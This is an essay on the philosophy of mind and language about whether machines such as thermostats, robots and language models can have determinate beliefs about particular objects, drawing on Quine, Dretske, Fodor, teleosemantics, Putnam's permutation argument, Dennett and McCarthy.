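# Whether AI Systems Can Have Determinate Beliefs About Particular Objects

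## What it means for a belief to be about one particular thing

A singular belief is about one particular thing, whereas a general belief is about whatever fits some description. Openshaw's *Singular Thoughts and De Re Attitude Reports* illustrates the difference with cats. Someone who looks at Leonard the cat and thinks "he is tired" has a thought about Leonard. Someone who wonders about the first cat born at sea, whichever cat that was, has at best a thought that some cat satisfies, and could have had the same thought if that cat had never existed.

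Philosophers have argued since the early twentieth century, when Bertrand Russell gave the topic its modern form, about what a thinker needs in order to have singular beliefs, which are beliefs about one particular thing. They agree only about the extremes. A person with no causal connection to an object can have no singular beliefs about it, and a person who has often seen the object and can reliably recognise it can have them. Openshaw quotes a 1981 summary of this consensus by the philosopher Martin Davies, and thinks that philosophers agree on little more today. Most machines fall between these extremes. A thermostat switches one particular boiler on and off. A language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to write more of it, can produce a page about a particular mathematician it has never seen. Both machines have some causal connection to the thing in question,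 but neither can recognise it as a person recognises a friend. Davies's two cases therefore leave open whether either machine has beliefs about that particular boiler or mathematician.

### Ralph and the spies

The standard example is W. V. Quine's, from *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956). "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" can mean that Ralph believes there are spies, as most people do. It can also mean that there is a certain person whom Ralph believes to be a spy. Logicians mark the difference by the position of the symbol ∃x, which abbreviates "there is an x such that":

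- General: Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy).
- Singular: ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy).

Ralph may believe that there are spies, or he may believe that a particular person is a spy. Quine called the difference "vast". As García-Carpintero (2014) remarks in *Singular Thought*, only the second, singular belief would make Ralph interesting to the FBI. Desires show the same ambiguity. A man who wants a sloop may want a particular boat, or he may want, in Quine's phrase, "mere relief from slooplessness".

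In Quine's harder version of the case, Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat under questionable circumstances and takes him for a spy. He has also once seen a grey-haired man at the beach, whom he knows as a pillar of the community and is sure is no spy. Ralph doesn't realize that both are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. To settle whether Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy, Quine treated singular belief as a relation among a believer, an object and a property, which holds however the object is described. Ralph stands in that relation to Ortcutt and being a spy, and also to Ortcutt and not being a spy. This does not make him irrational, since he does not believe of Ortcutt that he both is and is not a spy. Philosophers often describe such cases in terms of mental files, stored representations that each gather information the thinker takes to concern one individual. Ralph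 has two files that, unknown to him, concern the same man. So a thinker can have beliefs about a thing without being able to recognize it in every guise, which is a reason to hesitate before requiring that ability of an animal or a machine.

A singular belief requires more than a description that exactly one thing fits, as David Kaplan showed in *Quantifying In*. Suppose Ralph believes that there are spies and that no two of them are the same height. He can conclude, without investigating anybody, that the shortest spy is a spy. Suppose also that there really is exactly one shortest spy. Quine allowed a step from "Ralph believes that the so-and-so is a spy" to "Ralph believes of the so-and-so that he is a spy". By that step, there is an actual person whom Ralph believes to be a spy, yet Ralph has no information that would be useful to the FBI. Kaplan thought the problem was that the description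 fits the person without Ralph playing any significant role. He wanted a relation that connects Ralph himself to that person through a name or description Ralph uses.

Some philosophers give descriptions a larger role in thought about particular things. Pepp, in *Towards a Sensible Bifurcationism*, points out that people seem to think about a colleague's personal doctor, or the most recent common ancestor of everyone alive, using only a description. She grants that this makes such thought easy, since anyone who believes that there is a tallest human, a second tallest and so on can think about all of them. García-Carpintero also defends the view that descriptive information can help determine which object a singular thought is about.

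Ordinary speech does not settle the dispute. In one case from Openshaw's *Singular Representation* (2018), the Queen wants to honour an MI6 spy but may not see the files. Her assistant rolls a die to choose a continent, looks up the top-performing spy there, who is Bond, and tells the Queen only that there is a winner. At the ceremony the assistant says, "The Queen believes that Bond is a hero." The report seems to be true, even though the Queen has had nothing to do with Bond. Openshaw concludes that if the truth of such reports were enough to make a thought singular, the distinction between singular thoughts and others would collapse. The same caution applies to machines, since people readily say that a phone thinks they are still at the office. It is safer to reserve "singular belief" for cases where something more than a fitting description connects the believer to the object, leaving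 open for now what that connection is.

### Which thing, and whether there is a fact about it

The content of a mental state is the way it represents the world as being. Whether a belief is true depends on both its content and the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a belief that today is sunny, whose truth depends on the weather and on its being a belief that today is sunny rather than, say, that today is hot. In an interview, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), Tyler Burge observes that pains and tickles are not in themselves accurate or inaccurate, and so are not representational states.

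A singular belief is about one particular object, and its truth depends on that same object even in hypothetical situations. García-Carpintero gives the example of the claim that the first Spaniard to win the Tour de France came from Cuenca. The claim is false, because the first Spanish winner, Federico Bahamontes, came from Toledo. It would have been true if Luis Ocaña, the second Spanish winner, who did come from Cuenca, had won first. The claim that Bahamontes came from Cuenca would still have been false, because, as Saul Kripke argued, a name refers to the same person in such hypothetical situations.

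A belief's content is determinate, in the sense used here, when there is a fact about which object's properties decide whether the belief is true. Looseness about topics is less of a problem. Openshaw notes that "A U.K. prime minister once visited Myanmar" is in some sense about prime ministers, David Cameron, Myanmar and a visit. We don't have to choose among these topics, because it is clear enough what would make the sentence true. Determinacy fails when nothing fixes which object's properties count, and this can happen in four ways.

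- The state may attach to the wrong link in a causal chain, or to no link in particular. Light from a cow forms an image on the retina, which sets off activity in the brain. The activity depends on the cow and on the image alike, so why is it about the cow? Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, calls this the problem of distal content; a plainer name is the depth problem. It is not the same as asking what the state represents the object as. People who agree that certain cells in a toad's brain represent the worm in front of it still dispute whether they represent it as a worm, as a snack or as something small and long that moves.
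- Two objects may be exactly alike. P. F. Strawson imagined in 1959 that the universe contains another region that duplicates ours in every quality. Whatever description fits a cat here then fits a cat there too, and a thinker with only descriptions to rely on could have no thought whose truth depended on our region alone.
- An object brings its parts and its temporal stages with it. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts and a momentary slice of a rabbit's life. Quine made the difficulty famous with a linguist who hears "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and wonders which of these the word stands for. Burge thinks that biology does much to exclude the odder candidates, at least for perception, because rabbit parts figure so little in explanations of how animals eat, mate and find their way.
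- There may be no object at all. Ctesias, in another of Quine's examples, is hunting unicorns. On what Openshaw calls the received view, a singular thought depends on its object for having any content, so nobody can have one about a thing that does not exist. García-Carpintero wants to make room for singular representations that are empty. A language model that writes the life of a mathematician who never lived poses the same problem.

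Not knowing which thing a state is about is different from there being no fact about it. Ralph does not know that the man in the brown hat is Ortcutt, but he is, and an informed bystander could tell him so. The philosopher Fred Dretske reached a much stronger conclusion about simple creatures such as a bacterium whose internal magnet detects geomagnetic north. Garson reports that Dretske admitted that when an organism has only one mechanism for detecting a distant condition, there is no principled reason to say its state is about that condition rather than some nearer cause. Further study of the bacterium would not help, because both candidates fit everything there is to discover. This suggests testing whether two candidates would still fit equally well if we knew everything about a system's construction, history and surroundings. The test is hard to carry out on a large neural network because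 nobody knows nearly that much about one.

Knowing which thing a state is about does not settle whether the state is a belief. Pepp asks only what makes a particular thing be thought about, without assuming anything about the form the thought takes. Quine was pessimistic about belief, calling the boundary between those who believe something and those who do not quite believe it "a vague and obscure affair", though he was willing to use an English sentence to specify what a mouse fears when it fears a cat.

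A system can represent a particular object without having beliefs, and it can have beliefs that are not about any particular object. Burge holds that an animal can perceive a particular object, accurately or inaccurately, without being capable of thoughts with the structure of a sentence. Ralph's belief that there are spies, on the other hand, is a genuine belief but is about nobody in particular. So evidence that a robot keeps track of one cup does not yet show that it believes anything, and a chatbot's skill in argument does not show that its conclusions concern one John Smith rather than another.

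### Three uses of "registration"

Many states depend on an object without being beliefs. A common word for this dependence is "registration", which has three rather different meanings in the literature.

Burge uses "register" in the thinnest sense. As Gross explains it in *Perception and the Origins of Temporal Representation*, a creature's state registers something external when it correlates with that thing, or depends on it causally or counterfactually, through the senses. A salmon looking for its breeding ground swings its head from side to side, samples the water for chemical traces left on its journey out to sea, and heads for the side with more of them. Its internal state comes to correlate with the direction of the breeding ground. Burge sees no need to add that the state represents that direction, because the sampling and its connection to the muscles already explain the behaviour.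 He takes the same view of the thermostat, which Daniel Dennett made a stock example in debates about belief. According to a review of Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one can assign accuracy conditions to thermostats and plants, but they are trivial and explain nothing.

Jonathan Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, recalls that he introduced his use of "registration" in a 1976 book to explain how animals pursue goals. An animal that wants food does not do just anything that would bring it food. Bennett could arrange to feed an animal only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession, but the animal would go hungry unless it had somehow learned of the arrangement. The fact that an action would lead to the goal moves the animal to act only once the animal registers that fact. Bennett treats belief as a kind of registration that differs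 from other kinds in degree, though he conceded that he had probably not got the difference right.

Brian Cantwell Smith's *On the Origin of Objects* (1996) uses "register" in a much more demanding sense than Burge does. To register the world, in Smith's sense, is to find it made up of objects with properties and relations. A thermostat doesn't register anything in this sense, though it does register the temperature in Burge's.

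Here, "causal registration" means the thin notion in its causal form, in which an object or condition reliably causes a state. The term implies nothing about how the system uses that state. Burge also counts bare correlation, but correlation is a poor guide to particular objects because a state can correlate with things that played no part in producing it.

### Language models and agents

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how such a system works. The model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. Each layer updates every list with information from other tokens, so the numbers for "it" can come to reflect the noun that "it" stands for. The numbers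 computed along the way, called activations, are new for each input, whereas the weights normally stay fixed after training. The model then gives a probability to every possible next token; after "To be or not to", the most likely may be "be". It generates text by adding a likely token and repeating the process. In the first stage of training, an algorithm runs the model over a huge body of text, often trillions of words, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. The resulting model continues text well but cannot reliably hold a conversation or follow instructions, so developers train it further on sample exchanges and on responses that people have ranked, which favours helpful, honest and harmless answers.

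An agent is a language model inside a program that acts on what the model writes. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as to search the web or run code, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and this repeats until the task is complete. The system can therefore consult a mathematician's current web page instead of relying on what the model learned in training. Memory usually consists of notes or files that the program stores outside the network and later copies into the input, so an agent can use on Friday what it recorded about a customer on Monday. Some agents also have sensors, such as a robot's camera, whose signals the system converts into numbers the network can process. A robot's camera can take in light from the mathematician herself, while in a chatbot without tools, memory or sensors, the causal chain from her to the activations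 runs through the people who wrote about her and the text they left behind.

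## Whether a causal link to an object is enough

A photograph of one identical twin is not a photograph of her sister, even though it resembles both equally well. Dennis Stampe used this case in 1977 to argue that representation rests on causation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* retells it, the picture shows Judy rather than Trudy because Judy played the right part in producing it, and it would still be a picture of Judy if it looked nothing like her. A description that fits both twins could not single out one of them. A causal link can also distinguish a cat in our region of the universe from its double in Strawson's duplicate region, because only our cat reflects light into eyes in our region.

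A causal link to an object requires no sophistication from the thinker. A camera can register a person without having a concept of one. If causal registration were enough, a thermostat's state would be about its own boiler, and a baby could think about a particular toy without being able to describe it. Causation also appealed to philosophers who wanted to explain the mind in physical terms. Papic (2026) recalls in *The Persistence of Indeterminacy* that Fred Dretske compared this project to baking a mental cake from physical yeast and flour.

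The trouble is that everything has a great many causes. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, gives the example of a thought that his mother is tall. Her height helped to cause it, but so did his visiting his parents for Christmas, which gave him occasion to think about her height. The thought is obviously not about Christmas. Causal theories therefore differ mainly in how they separate the causes that count from the rest. (Gareth Evans attacked this "photograph model" of thought on another ground, that it leaves out the thinker's ability to tell the object from others.)

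### Information and error

Dretske's proposal in 1981 was that the mind is built out of information, which he defined with a probability. In Papic's statement of it:

A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s is the source of the signal, F is a property and k is whatever the receiver already knows. If we leave k aside, the condition is that the probability of s being F, given the signal, is 1. Fresh footprints in the snow carry the information that someone has walked there, at least for a receiver who knows how footprints come about. Dretske argued that mentioning the receiver's knowledge does not make his explanation of knowledge circular, because that knowledge can be traced back to signals that require none. He also required the link to rest on a law rather than on luck. If a distant room always happened to be as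 warm as this one, the thermometer here would still carry no information about that room, because a change there would not have moved the mercury.

The condition rules out error, because if the probability of s being F is 1 whenever the signal occurs, the signal never occurs when s is not F. Suppose a farmer's brain enters a certain state a hundred times, 95 times because of a cow and five times because of a horse at dusk. The probability of a cow, given the state, is 0.95, so the state does not carry the information that there is a cow. It does carry the information that there is a cow or a horse, and if that is its content, the farmer was right all hundred times. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It affects individuals as well as kinds, since a guard who mistakes Trudy for Judy would count as having correctly detected Judy-or-Trudy.

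Dretske tried to allow for error by letting a learning period fix the content of a mental state. Once a farmer has learned to respond to cows, a horse that triggers the same state produces a mistake. Fodor pointed out that a horse would also have triggered the state if it had turned up just before the learning period ended, so the farmer's training fits "cow or horse" as well as it fits "cow". We could add that the teacher meant cows, but then we would be explaining the content of one mind by the content of another.

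Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, objects that there is hardly ever a period of perfect correlation, because real learners make mistakes during training and go on improving for decades. Dretske later relaxed the requirement of perfect correlation. But if a probability below 1 is enough, the state that controls a bird's pecking indicates houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, all to some degree. Relaxing the requirement therefore allows for mistakes but loses the determinate content that the strict version provided.

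### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution starts from the thought that mistakes depend on correct uses, and not the other way round. Cows cause "cow" thoughts. A horse at dusk also causes one, but only because cows do and the horse looks like a cow. If cows stopped causing "cow" thoughts, horses would stop as well. If the farmer learned to recognise horses at dusk, cows would go on causing "cow" thoughts as before. In general, a mental symbol "X" means X if:

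1. it is a law that Xs cause "X"s;
2. anything else that causes "X"s does so only because Xs do, and Xs do not depend on it in the same way;
3. this dependence holds at a given moment, not just in the history of how the symbol arose.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivate at a bell only because food made them salivate first, though nobody thinks that salivation means food. The theory also covers "cow" thoughts that no cow causes, such as one prompted by the question of what kind of animal people call Bessie.

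But the dependence Fodor relies on is hard to specify. Cummins, in *Covariance II*, considers someone who takes shrews for mice because both look mousey. Fodor's account requires that if mice didn't cause "mouse" thoughts, shrews wouldn't either. This holds if a mousey look no longer causes "mouse" thoughts. But if mice stop causing them because a disfiguring disease has changed how mice look, shrews still cause them. So the asymmetry appears only if we choose the right way of breaking each link. Cummins admits that this objection is not decisive, but he doubts that so contrived a test could explain why a thought is about mice. It is also unclear why horses should cause "cow" thoughts only because cows do, when an electrode could set off the same brain state without any cows involved. Fodor cannot answer that the state already means cow, because the dependence was supposed to explain that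 meaning.

### Teleosemantics and the frog

If someone fills a car's tank with water, the fuel gauge reads "full". We call the reading wrong, even though the gauge is responding to liquid as it always does, because its function is to indicate fuel. Teleosemantics applies this idea to minds, holding that a state represents whatever evolution, learning or training selected it to carry information about. An engineer's purposes explain the gauge's function, but a theory of where purposes come from cannot assume purposes from the start. Most teleosemanticists therefore appeal to natural selection. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because doing so kept earlier hearts, and the animals that had them, in existence.

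In Bergman's simplified version of the standard example, a dark speck crosses a frog's field of vision and casts an image on its retina. The frog's nervous system responds with a state, X, that varies with the speck's position and speed and makes the frog turn its head and shoot out its tongue. The speck is an insect, and eating it helps the frog survive and breed. If somebody then fires a BB gun pellet past the frog, X occurs again and the frog snaps at the pellet. On Dretske's original account, X would be about flies or pellets, so the frog would have made no mistake. According to teleosemantics, what X represents depends instead on which past occurrences of X helped frogs survive. Catching pellets never did, so X does not represent pellets, no matter how many now fly past.

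It is less clear that the frog has made a mistake. Its ancestors caught flies by responding to small dark moving things, and the pellet is a small dark moving thing. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, describes the two main ways of deciding what X represents. Ruth Millikan asks what must be true for the use of a state to succeed. When a honeybee dances, the other bees fly off in the direction the dance indicates, and this has kept bees alive because there were flowers there. So the dance is about flowers. By the same reasoning, the frog's strike succeeds only if it catches food, so X represents food and responding to the pellet is an error. Karen Neander thinks it strange to say a frog is wrong when every part of it is working as it should, and takes X to represent the features that trigger it.

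Both approaches tend to overshoot the sensible answer. Neander's example against Millikan is a male hoverfly chasing a female. His ancestors bred successfully only with females that were fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs, so Millikan's view seems to imply that he misrepresents a female that a bat is about to eat. Critics of Neander reply that the pattern of light on the frog's retina sets off X even more directly than the speck does.

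### A camera, a lens image and a cup

This last objection is the depth problem again, and it is easiest to see in a machine. A robot's camera points at a cup. Light from the cup forms an image on the sensor, the sensor turns the image into numbers, and the program enters a state, C, that makes the arm reach out. C depends on the cup, the light, the image and the numbers. We would say C is about the cup, but it is hard to find anything in the causal chain that makes it about the cup rather than the image.

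Under Dretske's formula, the image is a better candidate than the cup for what an internal state C is about. If C occurs only when a certain image falls on the sensor, the probability of that image, given C, is 1. The probability that a cup is present, given C, is less than 1 if anything else, such as a photograph of a cup, can produce the same image.

Fodor's theory has a similar result. If we cut the link between the image and C, the cup no longer produces C. If we cut the link between cups and C by making all cups look like bowls, the old image still produces C. So the cup's link depends on the image's link and not the reverse, which makes C a state about the image. A better robot would recognise a cup from many sides, so many images would produce C. Then no single image would have the basic link, but neither would the cup, and C would have no meaning under Fodor's conditions. Fodor gave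 two reasons for thinking his theory escapes the problem, but Adams and Aizawa (1997) dispute them in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*.

Teleosemantics gives a better reason to say that the robot's state is about the cup and not the image of it. The engineers built the robot to fetch cups, and an image with no cup behind it would leave the arm nothing to pick up. Similarly, a frog gets food from the fly, not from the fly's image on its retina. But the image was also necessary for success, since a frog whose retina received no image of the fly would have gone hungry. In the general form of teleosemantics that Bergman extracts from the literature, every condition that had to hold for the state to do its job in the usual way is a candidate for its content, and that includes the image. Other philosophers look for an answer outside the causal chain, Burge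 in constancy and Donald Davidson in the responses that two creatures share. The purpose that favours the cup also belongs to the robot's engineers, so it does not yet show that the robot has a representation of its own.

### Duplicates, parts and missing objects

In the photograph example, a causal link determined which twin was pictured, but theories built on that idea often fail to settle which of two lookalikes a thought is about. Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, both minerals caused people to think "jade". Anything that stopped one from causing the thought would have stopped the other too, so neither link depends on the other in the one-sided way that Fodor requires. The same is true of Judy and Trudy for a guard who cannot tell them apart. On Dretske's account, the guard's state carries only the information that one or the other is there. Teleosemantics doesn't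 help much, because two flies that are exactly alike are equally nourishing. All three theories explain what a type of state means in general, and so leave out the particular occasion on which only Judy stood in front of the camera.

Parts and stages are harder still, since they are present on the same occasion. When the cup reflects light, so do its front surface and the momentary stage of the cup that exists while the shutter is open. Papic discusses a similar difficulty about words for kinds, called the qua problem. When somebody points at a sample and names it, the sample has many properties, and the name might stand for any of the corresponding kinds. Max Deutsch has proposed that the name stands for whichever property was causally relevant to the naming, just as we say that a hot liquid broke a glass because it was hot rather than because it was a liquid. Papic replies that several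 properties can be causally relevant to one event. That is not a problem when we are explaining why a glass broke, but a name must have only one referent. The reply seems to apply equally to a cup and its front surface.

A teleosemanticist could point out that biology explains frogs by the flies they eat, but a frog that eats a fly also eats the fly's parts. Bergman raises the stranger possibility that X represents insects until some future date and pellets afterwards, which fits the whole history of frogs so far. He thinks teleosemanticists are entitled to assume that some resemblances are natural and others contrived, since philosophers need this distinction for other purposes. The same assumption would probably favor whole flies over undetached fly parts as what X represents. If so, the choice between them depends on that assumption rather than on the causal history.

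A thing that doesn't exist can't cause anything. Fodor's theory can perhaps handle unicorns, because there might be a law that unicorns would cause "unicorn" thoughts if there were any. It has more trouble with Vulcan, a planet that nineteenth-century astronomers wrongly believed to orbit closer to the Sun than Mercury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that laws relate properties, so no law connects a thought to one individual planet. One could treat "Vulcan" as short for a description built out of meaningful parts, but then the astronomers believed only the general claim that some planet fits the description. Teleosemantics has an advantage over Dretske's formula because it lets the frog's X occur when there is no fly. But this works because X is about flies, which, unlike Vulcan, have existed.

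### From kinds to individuals

Vulcan shows a limit in the aims of these theories. They were meant to explain why a thought is about cows rather than horses, and hardly ever why it is about one cow rather than another. Hilary Putnam, in lectures published by the Gifford Archives, notes that Fodor's question concerns the basic meaning of the word "cat". Somebody may use the word on a particular occasion for a statue of a cat, and Putnam did not know what Fodor wanted to say about that.

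We cannot get a theory of singular belief by taking a theory of kinds and replacing the kind with an individual. Robert Rupert has proposed that a term for a natural kind means the kind whose members trigger it at the highest rate. Suppose that a guard's "Judy" state occurs at nine of his ten meetings with Judy, and also at his only meeting with Trudy. The rate is 90% for Judy and 100% for Trudy, so by Rupert's rule the state would be about Trudy. Rupert meant the rule only for kinds, so this is not an objection to him.

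Dretske dealt with individuals separately in a later book, *Naturalizing the Mind*. McIntyre (1999), in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, explains Dretske's view with a speedometer. When the needle points to 50, the speedometer represents a speed of 50 kilometres per hour because it was designed to do so. Which car the reading is about depends on where the speedometer is installed. If it is moved from my car to yours, the same reading is about your car. On a workbench, it still represents a speed, but not the speed of any object. So the instrument's function determines the property, and an outside causal or contextual relation determines the object. Dretske thought that, strictly speaking, the instrument represents only the property.

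A state's function and its causal history can together determine which object it is about. If the robot's state C has the function of indicating cups, then C is about the cup in the causal chain that produced it, not the light or the image. The chain also distinguishes this cup from an identical one in another kitchen. But this works only if C's function really is to indicate cups, which was the point in dispute. Combining function and causation may be the best that a theory of this sort can offer, and it is much better than a causal link alone.

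A speedometer has a causal link to a car, but its reading is not much like Ralph's belief about Ortcutt, the man in the brown hat. The speedometer is about my car only while it is in my car. If someone moves it to yours, nothing in it concerns mine any longer, and the same is true of a thermostat moved to another house. Ralph still believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy after Ralph has gone home and can no longer see him. For that, something in Ralph must stay tied to that man when the man is no longer acting on his senses.

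### Whether to accept some indeterminacy

Bergman's 2021 paper suggests that teleosemanticists should stop trying to decide whether the frog's internal state, X, represents a speck or a fly. They disagree even about which answer a successful theory should give, and they share no intuition that could settle it. He thinks the best explanation is that there is no single right answer. On his view, X has several contents, and each captures something true about what X indicates or why snapping makes sense. The range is limited, because nobody thinks that X represents pellets or distant helicopters. If frogs could talk and had a sentence as indeterminate as X, a frog that heard it would still know what to do.

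Bergman argues that inference keeps this problem from spreading to human beliefs. Suppose a frog with an internal state X learns to ignore any speck that follows the pop of a BB gun. If X meant "speck", learning would have made the frog worse at its task, since it now ignores real specks. It makes more sense if X was about food all along. A belief can also lead to any number of actions, depending on what else the believer thinks, so we cannot determine its content from the success of one kind of action. The condition that makes the belief useful for all of them is that it is true. Bergman calls the argument "somewhat impressionistic" and credits Peter Schulte with raising the difficulty that X's content might change as the frog learns.

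In 2024 he gave up one of his earlier arguments, which compared the frog's state to vague words such as "tall" that are indeterminate but perfectly usable. He now thinks that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon, but that the case for accepting indeterminacy survives without the comparison. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues instead that teleosemantics can assign determinate contents if we attend more closely to what functions explain. Papic says that no such attempt has won general acceptance.

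Papic is more pessimistic than either of them. She starts from Saul Kripke's sceptic, who asks how you know that by "plus" you have always meant addition and not "quaddition", which gives the same results for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If you have never added numbers that large, all your past sums fit both. Papic takes from Kripke three requirements on a theory of content: it must assign the right contents, explain how a representation can be incorrect, and do both without presupposing content. She examines direct causal theories of reference, teleosemantics, and theories that derive content from conscious experience, and finds that none meets all three. She thinks teleosemantics would have a further problem even if it met them, because nobody can tell by reflection what selection shaped their states to do. The contents it assigns may therefore not be the ones that make sense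 of a person's reasoning.

Her conclusion covers only the theories she examines. She sets aside the view that content is a basic fact with no further explanation and the view that content does not exist. She also reads Kripke's argument as showing that nobody has yet answered the question, not that nobody could.

For beliefs about particular objects, it matters a great deal which candidates remain. If X is indeterminate between "speck" and "insect", both candidates still represent the same thing, the one flying past the frog, so there can still be a fact about which object X concerns. The image on the retina is a different object, and Bergman has not decided whether it is a genuine candidate. If the robot's state C were equally about the cup and the image, there would be no fact about whether C was correct when someone held a photograph of a cup in front of the camera.

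## How richer connections narrow down what a state is about

A robot with a single state for cups gives an interpreter little to work with, so the state could be about the cup or about its image. Adding more states does not by itself remove the ambiguity, even though an interpretation then has to make sense of all of them at once. Suppose a control system looks after several boilers and stores sentences about them. However many sentences it stores, one can match its names to different boilers, reinterpret its predicates accordingly, and keep every sentence true. This is the permutation argument, which Quine and Hilary Putnam made famous.

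### Three boilers

A cellar holds three boilers, a, b and c. Boiler a is on, and b and c are off. The system stores:

- N is on.
- M is off.
- K is off.

The names stand for three different boilers, and "off" applies to whichever boilers "on" does not. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to assign the names to the boilers, and all six make the stored sentences true, provided that "on" applies only to the boiler N names. The obvious reading is that N is a, while M and K are b and c. If N is b instead, "N is on" seems false because b is off, but it is true if "on" applies only to b, and nothing so far rules that out.

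If we now add a sensor that ties "on" to boiler a alone, N must be a. Two assignments remain, because M could be b and K could be c, or the reverse. The system is right about the whole cellar on both, but the difference matters once it stores "M leaks", because somebody has to send the plumber to one boiler or the other. A second sensor that ties "leaks" to b leaves only the assignment on which M is b and K is c.

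| N | M | K | What "on" would have to apply to | Fits the first sensor | Fits both sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | a | yes | yes |
| a | c | b | a | yes | no |
| b | a | c | b | no | no |
| b | c | a | b | no | no |
| c | a | b | c | no | no |
| c | b | a | c | no | no |

Let π be any rule that shuffles the things in the world, pairing each thing x with one thing π(x) and no two things with the same one. Now let every name that stood for x stand for π(x), and every predicate that applied to x apply to π(x). The thing "n" stood for was among the old Fs exactly when the thing it now stands for is among the new Fs, so "n is F" keeps its truth value. The same goes for sentences about relations and sentences with "every" and "some". In an example from PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument*, "cat" applies to cats*, which might be cherries.

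Lewis (1984) points out in *Putnam's Paradox* that the world only needs to contain enough things for the names to refer to. If a cellar had only two boilers, three names for different boilers in it could not all refer to something. Putnam took the absurd result that "cat" might really refer to cherries to count against a strong form of realism, on which a theory could pass every possible test and still be false. He did not accept the result itself.

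The two sensors narrowed the six possible assignments to one. Storing another thousand sentences would have left all six possible if their predicates were as unconstrained as "on" was at the start.

### Dennett's thermostat

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, asks what it is to have beliefs. To predict what a system will do, we can treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett holds that any system is a believer if we can reliably predict a lot of its behaviour this way. On this view, called interpretationism, the system has whatever beliefs the most predictive interpretation attributes to it.

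Attributing beliefs and desires to something has to give us predictions we couldn't already make. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it wants to remain at the centre of the civilised world and thinks it is there already, but we already knew it wouldn't move. Dennett also denies that whether something has beliefs depends on who is looking. Martians with perfect physics could predict every movement of a stockbroker's finger as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But if they never thought of him as having beliefs, they would miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

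Dennett had earlier said very little about what must go on inside a believer. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) recalls Dennett's example of two robots that act just like a woman called Mary. One works as Mary's mind does and the other works quite differently, yet Dennett would ascribe the same beliefs to all three. Stich wants to keep much of the theory but drop the idea that beliefs are merely useful devices for prediction. In *True Believers*, Dennett partly answers this kind of worry by using a thermostat to argue that successful prediction does constrain a believer's insides once the believer is complicated enough.

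Dennett first grants a simple thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but then takes most of this back. The device has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so at most it believes that the A is too F, and that to make the A more F it should do K. With a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett says its state is about this particular boiler because the belief "is fastened to the boiler". Attaching the device to something else would change the content without changing anything inside the device.

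Dennett then adds connections. The thermostat gets an eye that can pick out people huddling and shivering, and an ear, so that people can tell it how cold they are. It gets enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the strips that keep draughts out. The state for "too cold" can now come from a thermometer, a remark or an inference, and it can lead to a purchase or an inspection. Such a device would be useless for running a train. Each addition reduces the number of interpretations that fit the device, until "practically (but never in principle)" only one is left. At that point Dennett is willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about "this very room".

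He describes the result as a constraint in two directions. If we hold the device's internal state fixed, it will work properly only in a very specific environment. If we let the state vary and move the device somewhere new, its sensors will detect the change and put it into a state that suits the new place. A simple thermostat cannot detect such a change, so it would carry on as before if we attached it to a water tank.

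The additions help in different ways. An eye, like the sensors in the cellar, ties a predicate to something outside the system. The facts about Winnipeg are additional stored sentences, and they narrow the interpretation only because other connections already limit what "cold" can mean.

### McCarthy on thermostats

Dennett credits John McCarthy with an analogy that explains why one interpretation should win in practice. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy compares finding out what a machine believes to solving a cryptogram. We guess a cipher that turns the text into a plausible message. We don't prove that no other cipher would work, but rival solutions almost never turn up unless the text is very short.

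The codebreaking analogy is weaker than it looks, because a codebreaker assumes that the message is in a known language whose words already have meanings. Someone using the permutation argument can accept the deciphered words "attack at dawn" and then reassign what "dawn" stands for, however long the message is. McCarthy's point holds if something has already ruled out contrived interpretations.

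McCarthy ascribes exactly three beliefs to his thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK. Its one goal is that the room should be OK. It has no opinion about whether the heat is on. It also doesn't understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat. McCarthy still thinks it is legitimate to ascribe these beliefs, because doing so expresses the same information about the thermostat as it would about a person. It can also be useful for repairs. If someone has cut the wires to the furnace, it helps the repairer to say that the thermostat still knows the room is too cold. Complexity is not the main test for ascribing beliefs, since cars are more complex than thermostats but it is hard to ascribe any beliefs to them.

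So Dennett's simple thermostat has beliefs about a boiler, while McCarthy's has beliefs about a room and none about its boiler. These two careful interpreters disagree about much the same device, and very little in it could prove either of them wrong.

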